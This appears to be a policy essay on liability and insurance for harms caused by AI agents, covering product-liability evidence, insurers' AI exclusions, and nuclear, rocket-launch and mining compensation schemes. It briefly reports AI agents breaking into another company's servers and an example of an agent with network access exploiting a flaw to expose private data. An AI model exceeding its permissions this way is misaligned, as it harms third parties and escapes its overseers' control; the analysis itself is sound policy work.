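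Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how liability affects a company's decision to investigate a risk. He found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, according to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. The effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether the court judges the decision to investigate or only the precautions the company took. In another 1992 paper, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can make companies gather too much information, because companies that meet the standard owe nothing.

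In this example, a strictly liable developer runs the $1 million test only if it thinks the chance of a failure is above about 10.5%. A developer that is confident its agent is safe will skip the test, and liability will then work like a tax, as the critics say, although it will still compensate victims. AI developers know that hidden failures are possible, but they may be too confident about a particular system, as OpenAI presumably was when it restarted its tests in July.

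### Reasons a company might still not look

Insurance can discourage developers from testing for unknown risks. Suppose the failure in the example can't be fixed. A fair premium for the untested agent is $2 million. If the developer tests the agent and the insurer sees the result, the premium will either rise to $10 million or fall to zero. A developer that dislikes uncertainty may prefer to pay the $2 million and not test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can have this effect under both strict liability and negligence.

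Research into dangers may also help competitors more than the company that pays for it. Suppose five developers use the same design, so either all their agents have the hidden failure or none do, and a $4 million test would reveal which. The test would save each developer only $1.9 million ($2 million of expected liability minus $0.1 million for the fix), so none would pay for it alone, though together they would save $9.5 million. Ben-Shahar cites economists who suggested placing full liability on the company best able to do the research. The developers could also share the cost of the test.

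Finding a danger in a product already on sale can be expensive. A developer that announces a flaw in an agent with a million users has to fix the flaw and may alert people to claims they didn't know they had. In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005), Ben-Shahar argues that existing product liability law weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn about the risks of products already in use.

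The law could instead give companies a financial reason to keep evidence. Under a proposal by Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, which Ben-Shahar describes, a company would be liable for an injury of uncertain cause if it had the best opportunity to prevent the uncertainty. A developer that kept no logs might then have to pay when nobody could tell whether its agent or another company's had damaged a database.

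### What companies did when liability rose

Most of the evidence concerns innovation, which is an imperfect measure of care. A company that faces more liability may do more safety research, but it may also stop selling risky products.

In a 1993 paper, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers, using the cost of liability insurance in the 1980s to measure how much liability each one faced. At the average level, liability increased the ratio of research and development spending to sales by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced innovation. Galasso and Luo point out in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) that the data compare different companies at one time. Innovative companies may attract more lawsuits, which would produce a similar pattern even if liability had no effect on research.

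In a 2017 study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo tried to identify cause and effect by examining American states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Patenting of medical devices fell significantly in those states. The likely explanation is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, so manufacturers have less reason to invent them.

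Their implant study found the opposite effect. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had much more money. Around the same time, patients with breast implants were suing silicone suppliers. Implants were a tiny market for these suppliers, and many stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

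Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This difference makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

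DuPont's usual policy had been to tell device makers that testing implants was their job. When the lawsuits came, it had little reason to start testing them itself, because they brought in so little revenue. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model might likewise refuse to serve hospitals instead of investigating what could go wrong there. Galasso and Luo think AI is a natural setting for this problem, because many of the companies that build on such models are small and could go bankrupt, leaving the supplier to pay.

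A third study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), comes closer to measuring care. It follows 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuit ended, and the companies' patenting did not slow down. Reports of deaths and injuries suggest the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

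This is good evidence that lawsuits can make products safer, but it does not show that the companies searched for dangers nobody had noticed, because the lawsuits had already drawn attention to particular dangers. Another result suggests that companies have a reason to avoid searching in public. For twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of device problems in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public significantly affected how likely companies were to be sued.

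Fear of liability can also end a useful product even if the company wins in court. According to Viscusi, G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive. The device brought in only $11 million a year, so Searle stopped selling it. New products may be especially vulnerable. In a 1999 experiment by Viscusi, which Galasso and Luo cite, judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A developer that expected judges to have this preference might keep selling an old agent with well-known faults.

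### The European study of the development-risk defence

The study most directly relevant to unknown defects is *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, which Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, completed for the European Commission in 2004. The institute asked producers what they would do if they could no longer rely on the development-risk defence. Of those who answered, 36% said they would spend more on safety research, 32% would try to buy insurance, 24% would stop or greatly reduce innovation, and 8% expected no significant change.

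Only 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations contacted replied, so 36% represents about nine respondents. Producers who wanted to keep the defence also had a reason to predict that innovation would suffer without it.

Companies' existing practices may be more informative. Finland and Luxembourg had removed the defence for all products, yet 94% of producers said they took no special measures when exporting there. Insurers asked about exports to North America but not about exports to these two countries. Finland remained one of Europe's most innovative countries. Companies may have ignored the difference because both markets are small, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what would happen if the whole EU removed the defence.

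Fondazione Rosselli found no evidence that the absence of the defence had significantly hindered innovation, but still recommended keeping the defence. It worried that companies could not insure against development risks and would invest less in radical innovations. It suggested that governments might instead make producers liable if they had been negligent in assessing such risks. This rule resembles the duty to investigate in the testing example, and would have the same weakness if courts could not tell how much investigation was enough.

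The study also explains why strict liability may have less effect inside a company than in theory. Engineers do not personally pay for the harm their product causes. They follow internal procedures, and usually the worst they face is losing their jobs for ignoring one. Strict liability therefore makes a difference only if managers respond with better procedures, such as a longer test before release. Such procedures are easier to design for a danger somebody can describe than for one nobody has imagined. The study also cites reports that American companies avoided writing down product defects for fear of lawsuits, and that faulty designs often stayed in use as a result.

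### Vaccines and the no-fault fund

When companies expect to pay much more in liability than they earn, they may stop selling the product, as some American vaccine makers did in the 1980s. Early that decade, parents blamed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for their children's seizures and brain damage. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers faced nine lawsuits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. The country ran short of the vaccine when Lederle had production problems in 1984.

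Later research gave little support to the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. The manufacturers therefore seem to have left the market because of the cost and uncertainty of the lawsuits, whether or not it had a serious hidden defect. More testing could not have fully protected them, because juries might still have blamed the vaccine for illnesses it had not caused.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first claim compensation from a federal fund. They don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that the manufacturer was careless. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, finances the fund. Claimants who reject the fund's decision can still sue, but the Act greatly restricts what they can sue for.

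Even this scheme depends partly on precedent. The government publishes a table listing recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. A family whose child suffers a new side effect has to prove that the vaccine caused it, which is hardest when nobody has studied the side effect. Under a similar fund for AI agents, the first victims of a new harm might also struggle to show that an agent caused it.

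The Act also removed some of the manufacturers' financial reasons to improve their vaccines, because the tax is the same for safer and more dangerous vaccines against the same diseases. In *Bruesewitz*, the parents of a girl who had developed seizures argued that the manufacturer should have sold a safer design. The Court held that the Act bars all such claims. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. The majority thought that regulators and federal research programmes would do so.

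Manufacturers did not stop innovating. According to Galasso and Luo, the economist Amy Finkelstein found that three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 Act, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects also came into general use for American infants in the late 1990s. But the other two policies did not concern liability, and nobody knows whether the safer vaccine would have arrived sooner if parents had kept the right to sue over design.

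### What AI developers have done so far

The evidence on AI developers is thin and mostly concerns chatbots. In September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits may well have contributed to these decisions, but legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots. Both companies were responding to a danger that was widely known by then.

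Anthropic's review of its test runs and OpenAI's technical report both came before the lawsuits. Both companies may have acted partly because they expected legal trouble, but they also had reputations to protect. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often unnecessary where market forces and regulation already encourage safety. Their argument is weaker for harm to third parties such as Hugging Face, because a developer's customers may not care much about harm to other people.

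Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. This is an informed prediction rather than a finding about what AI companies have done. Axios also reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July attack. Such requests keep existing evidence available, but they don't give developers a reason to look for new dangers or write down what they find.

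Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, is more sceptical. Ball says that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent extreme disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such risks. He mentions empirical evidence for this but cites none. He also notes that lawmakers limited liability for several successful technologies, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches. But lawmakers may protect technologies they already consider valuable, so these examples do not prove that limiting liability caused the success.

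The EU's new product liability rules may eventually provide better evidence if some member states remove the development-risk defence for AI and others keep it. Researchers could then compare how much developers test the agents they sell in each country. Fondazione Rosselli had trouble with similar comparisons because most large companies sold their products across Europe. Comparisons of AI developers may face the same problem, since they tend to release the same model everywhere.

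## Whether anyone can price a harm that has never happened

Requiring developers to buy insurance or post a bond protects victims only if someone can decide how much money is needed and what the insurance or bond should cost. Insurers do this routinely for house fires and car crashes. They have much less information about harms from AI agents, and by the summer of 2026 many American insurers had obtained permission to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies.

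### How insurers set a price

An insurer estimates how often a loss will happen (its frequency) and how much it will cost (its severity). Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, and each fire costs $300,000.

Expected losses = 10,000 × 1/1,000 × $300,000 = $3 million a year

Each owner's share is $300, plus something for the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer also relies on the fires being independent, meaning that one house burning down doesn't make the others more likely to burn. About ten houses burn in a typical year and almost never more than twenty, so $6 million covers every claim in nearly any year.

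Now suppose 10,000 businesses use the same AI agent, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden fault costs every one of them $300,000. The expected losses are still $3 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $3 billion in the year the fault appears. It must keep $3 billion available at all times. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the businesses have to pay another $150 million a year, which is $15,000 each on top of the original $300.

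The same thing can happen inside a single company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a run of faulty goods, so one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. Insuring more customers doesn't help the insurer if they all use the same few models.

Frequency is the hardest figure to estimate for a first-of-kind harm, because there are no past losses to count. Years without a disaster are only limited evidence that the risk is low. If an AI disaster had a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. Ten such years are therefore compatible with an annual chance of either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. For a disaster costing $50 billion, the fair premium is $5 billion a year at 1 in 10 and $50 million a year at 1 in 1,000.

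Past losses may also be a poor guide to the losses the next model will cause. Weil and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to fail less often through incompetence, but think that misaligned ones could do more damage.

Severity is somewhat easier to estimate, but a liability insurer pays what a court awards, so it has to guess how judges will treat a kind of harm they have never considered.

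*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, applies a nine-part test of insurability that insurers have used for more than forty years. Generative AI fails outright on loss frequency, the largest possible loss and information asymmetry, meaning that insurers know much less than their customers. Insurers often can't tell which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards it describes exist. CSIS considers this information gap the most basic problem and thinks the others would be easier to fix once insurers could check these things.

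Near misses can supply some of the missing data. Anthropic's review of its test runs, for example, gives a rough frequency for break-ins under one faulty setup. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to collect reports of AI incidents in a database modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. Such a database would help insurers price break-ins, but not a disaster with no earlier warning signs.

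### What ordinary policies now leave out

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered harm involving it by default. Insurers call this arrangement "silent AI", and they have charged nothing for the risk they carry under it. According to a report cited in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is of this kind.

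Verisk's Insurance Services Office drafts the standard wording that most American insurers build on. Since January 2026, it has offered them three optional exclusions for harm from AI, which they can add to general liability policies. These policies cover a business when it injures other people or damages their property. The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover products and finished work.

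Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, removes coverage for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes the definition of generative AI used in all three forms: "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. That definition would include most AI agents. If the company that sold the household assistant had this exclusion in its policy, its insurer would probably refuse to pay for the elderly man's overdose.

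These exclusions apply even to harms nobody foresaw. Claimants and developers argue over how broadly to describe a new harm, but insurers have settled the question in their own favour by choosing the broadest description available. W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. It applies even when a customer fails to notice that somebody else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

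A policyholder may lose cover by using even a small amount of AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and nothing else on the job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may refuse the whole claim.

The same article reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted the exclusions that insurers had filed with state regulators. It found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 records by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG were among the insurers that had filed by April. CSIS cites a news report that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests.

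These figures show what insurers are allowed to do, not what they have done. One filing may apply to thousands of policies or to none. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He defended exclusions by arguing that an insurer that can't exclude one unfamiliar risk may refuse to cover the business at all. Customers and their brokers may push back when policies are renewed. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes the head of one of the largest brokers warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

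### What specialist insurers offer

Some insurers now sell cover that explicitly mentions AI. CFC, a British specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, according to CSIS. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC then added it to its intellectual property policy in September. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures the tool's performance. Testudo, a start-up, designed a policy for businesses that use generative AI. The policy covers injuries, property damage and financial loss that AI errors cause to other people.

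These products show that insurers can price AI risk when they can inspect a particular system doing a particular job. But CSIS reports that maximum coverage is usually $25 million to $50 million. According to Big "I", Testudo also declined at its launch to insure AI developers, whose mistakes could affect everyone at once.

AI developers have little insurance compared with what they might owe. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has about $300 million in coverage, which is 0.6% of the losses from a $50 billion disaster. Anthropic had to pay much of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has promised to reimburse others for certain losses, with no upper limit.

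CSIS warns that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a hospital or a builder whose clients demand proof of insurance, but it isn't true of the leading developers, which have kept releasing models without enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. Exclusions may therefore slow down cautious users of AI more than the companies that create the largest risks.

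### How insurers responded to the summer's incidents

The July attack raised questions mainly about cyber insurance, which pays for a company's own losses from a hack as well as for claims against it. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) says that standard policies were not written for an event like this. The gap is probably smaller for Hugging Face than for OpenAI, because outside agents got into Hugging Face's servers without permission. Cyber policies describe that sort of event, and it may not matter much whether a human gave the order.

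If Hugging Face had such a policy, it could recover the cost of its investigation without proving that OpenAI was careless or that anyone could have foreseen the attack. This kind of insurance avoids most of the legal obstacles that the first victim of a new harm faces. It doesn't make the developer more careful, though, because the victim pays the premium. The victim's insurer might sue the developer to get its money back, but it would face the same obstacles.

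Insurance cover is less certain when a company's own agent does the damage. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a business that gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. The agent instead exploits one of the flaws and exposes private data. The insurer might say that no hack took place, because no outsider attacked and the agent had permission to access the network.

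Most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal. QBE, an Australian insurer, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". But some executives were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations at once. Their caution is understandable, since a $50 billion disaster would cost more than three times what the global cyber insurance market was worth in 2025 (nearly $15 billion).

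Insurers can evidently price small, familiar losses from AI, but for the largest losses they offer limited cover or none. Governments have faced this problem with other technologies, and three American schemes are examples of what they can do when the price is unknown.

### Nuclear power: a pool that pays afterwards

In 1957 there were hardly any commercial reactors, and none had ever had a serious accident. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. It reported estimates of that accident's probability ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor. A fair annual premium for that damage would have been between $7 and $70,000 per reactor.

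Insurers set their coverage at what they could afford to lose, $60 million per nuclear reactor, without trying to resolve how to price an unprecedented accident. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the public money with a pool. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Nobody has to estimate the chance of an accident to set these contributions, since operators pay them only if one happens. The proposal to make AI developers cover one another's unpaid damages would work similarly. But there are about 95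 reactors and only a handful of leading developers, so five developers would have to contribute more than $3 billion each to raise the same amount.

Victims bear any loss above the cap unless Congress votes more money, and the Act commits Congress only to consider doing so. The cap looks low compared with the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and decontamination alone would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then around $120 billion.

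In return for the cap, Congress made claims easier to win. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators must give up several defences, including that nobody was at fault and that an unforeseeable event intervened. Victims still have to prove that the accident harmed them. A similar rule would remove the main obstacle for the first victim of an AI agent, but its effect would depend on who decides what counts as extraordinary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial reactor, did not qualify because too little radiation had escaped.

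Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and they began covering families' evacuation expenses within days. The Price-Anderson scheme paid claims promptly when losses were modest, but no accident has ever drawn on the pool funded by reactor operators.

The effect of the nuclear industry's insurance arrangements on safety is hard to judge. After Three Mile Island, operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Operators had good reason to care about one another's safety because each could be charged for another's accident. But federal regulation became stricter at the same time, and the accident had also shown operators that they could lose a whole reactor. An AI developer would not suffer a comparable loss of its own if its agents damaged another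 company.

### Rocket launches: insuring a calculated worst case

Under a 1988 law, a company that wants to launch a rocket must buy insurance up to the "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration calculates for each launch. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The agency can require at most $500 million of insurance for such harm. The government promises to pay claims above the insured amount if Congress votes the money, up to a limit that had reached about $2.7 billion by 2012. The launch company is liable for anything above that limit.

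A new rocket has no record of its own, so the regulations require engineers to base their initial risk estimate on the early flights of other new rockets built in similar circumstances. They then simulate where the debris would fall and how many people it might hit. An AI regulator could adapt the first step by looking at how earlier models behaved when developers first tested them. The second step would be much harder because falling debris follows known physics, while an AI agent could search for a way into a hospital's computer systems.

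The calculation can go wrong even for rockets. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Federal Aviation Administration was still valuing each death or injury at $3 million, the figure it had used since 1988. Insurers and modelling experts told the auditors that this was probably too low. If the figure is too low, the required insurance may be too small, and the government then takes over the risk sooner than Congress intended.

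By the time of that audit, no licensed launch had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. Insurance probably contributed only a little to that record. A company can lower its maximum probable loss by flying over the ocean instead of a city, but the agency's safety rules would usually require a safe route anyway.

### Mines: bonds for a cost that everybody expects

Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they start digging, large enough for the state to restore the land if they do not. Many metal mines on federal land need one too. Restoring the land is a certain cost rather than a possible one, and engineers have done it many times. These schemes should therefore be easier to run than a bond for AI agents, but regulators have still often asked for too little.

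In 2008 GAO examined bonds worth about $982 million for 1,463 metal and other hardrock mines on land managed by one federal agency. At 52 of the mines, the bond did not cover the estimated cost of restoration. GAO put the total shortfall at $61 million. The agency had put it at $28 million because it subtracted surpluses at some mines from deficits at others, even though it could not move money between them.

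The bonds fall about 6% short of estimated costs, but the estimates can be far too low. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in 1992, the state held a bond of a few million dollars. Cyanide and acidic water leaked from the site, and the clean-up cost more than $150 million, most of which the public paid.

Long-lasting water pollution is the closest thing in mining to a first-of-kind harm. Regulators generally may not approve a coal mine they expect to pollute water permanently, so the original bond doesn't cover water treatment. If the pollution appears anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money from a company that may no longer have any income. A bond for an AI agent would have the same weakness if the authority based it only on harms it had already thought of.

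Some states also allowed large coal companies to guarantee the work with a promise instead of money. Three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion of these "self-bonds" outstanding. Later agreements replaced much of this with other guarantees, but in 2018 GAO advised Congress to consider ending self-bonding. A rule that accepted an AI developer's own balance sheet as security would have the same flaw, since a disaster might bankrupt the company and leave it unable to pay.

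Bonds can nevertheless make companies more careful when somebody enforces them. The best evidence comes from Texas, which began requiring bonds from all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers, mostly small ones, left the market. Pollution and other environmental problems then fell sharply. The bonds worked partly by excluding companies, as critics of bonds fear, but the companies that left tended to have poor environmental records.

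### Whether government should insure the largest losses

In all three schemes, the public or the victims bear part of the largest losses. Supporters of a government guarantee for AI argue that it is better to admit this in advance. A government can borrow far more than any insurer and repay the money over decades, and it would probably have to help disaster victims even if it had not promised to. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a guarantee for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on Price-Anderson, and introduce it in stages.

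Terrorism insurance is another possible model. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies without charging for it, much as they have covered AI. After the attacks they began to exclude it, and Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer the cover and pays most of their losses above a certain level. The Washington research institute FDD (2025) proposes a similar programme for cyberattacks, and argues that it would cost taxpayers almost nothing because the government could recover its payments afterwards.

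Recovering the money later protects taxpayers, but it may not make anyone more careful. If the government collected it through a charge on all insurance policies, policyholders who don't develop AI would help pay for a developer's mistake. Charging AI developers instead, as Price-Anderson charges reactor operators, would at least give them a reason to watch one another.

The main objection to a government guarantee is that it subsidises risk, but how much this matters depends on how rich the developer is. In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster, the developer with $1 billion already ignores most of the harm. A guarantee would compensate the victims without making that developer any less careful, although it might attract more companies into the business.

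A developer rich enough to pay the full $50 billion, by contrast, has an expected liability of $50 million a year, so it would spend $10 million on a precaution that halves the risk and saves it $25 million. If the law capped its liability at $10 billion, as Price-Anderson caps the liability of reactor operators, the same precaution would save it only $5 million, and it would not pay for it.

This is a good reason to separate the guarantee from the cap. The government could pay victims quickly and then recover as much as possible from the developer that caused the harm. Congress capped liability in 1957 because companies would not build reactors without a cap, but AI developers have built their systems without one.

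The government could also charge developers for the guarantee. It would know the right price no better than an insurer would, and economists disagree about the value of such protection even after decades of experience with nuclear power. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the Price-Anderson cap was worth about $22 million a year to each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. But unlike a free guarantee, even a rough charge would give developers some reason to limit the danger if it rose with a model's ability to attack computers.

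The greater risk is that the charge would be too low for political reasons. The federal flood insurance programme has long charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted, although insurers know a great deal about floods. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt, and the programme still owed the Treasury more than $20 billion. AI developers have more money to spend on lobbying than most homeowners, and nobody could prove the developers' premiums were too low until a disaster happened.
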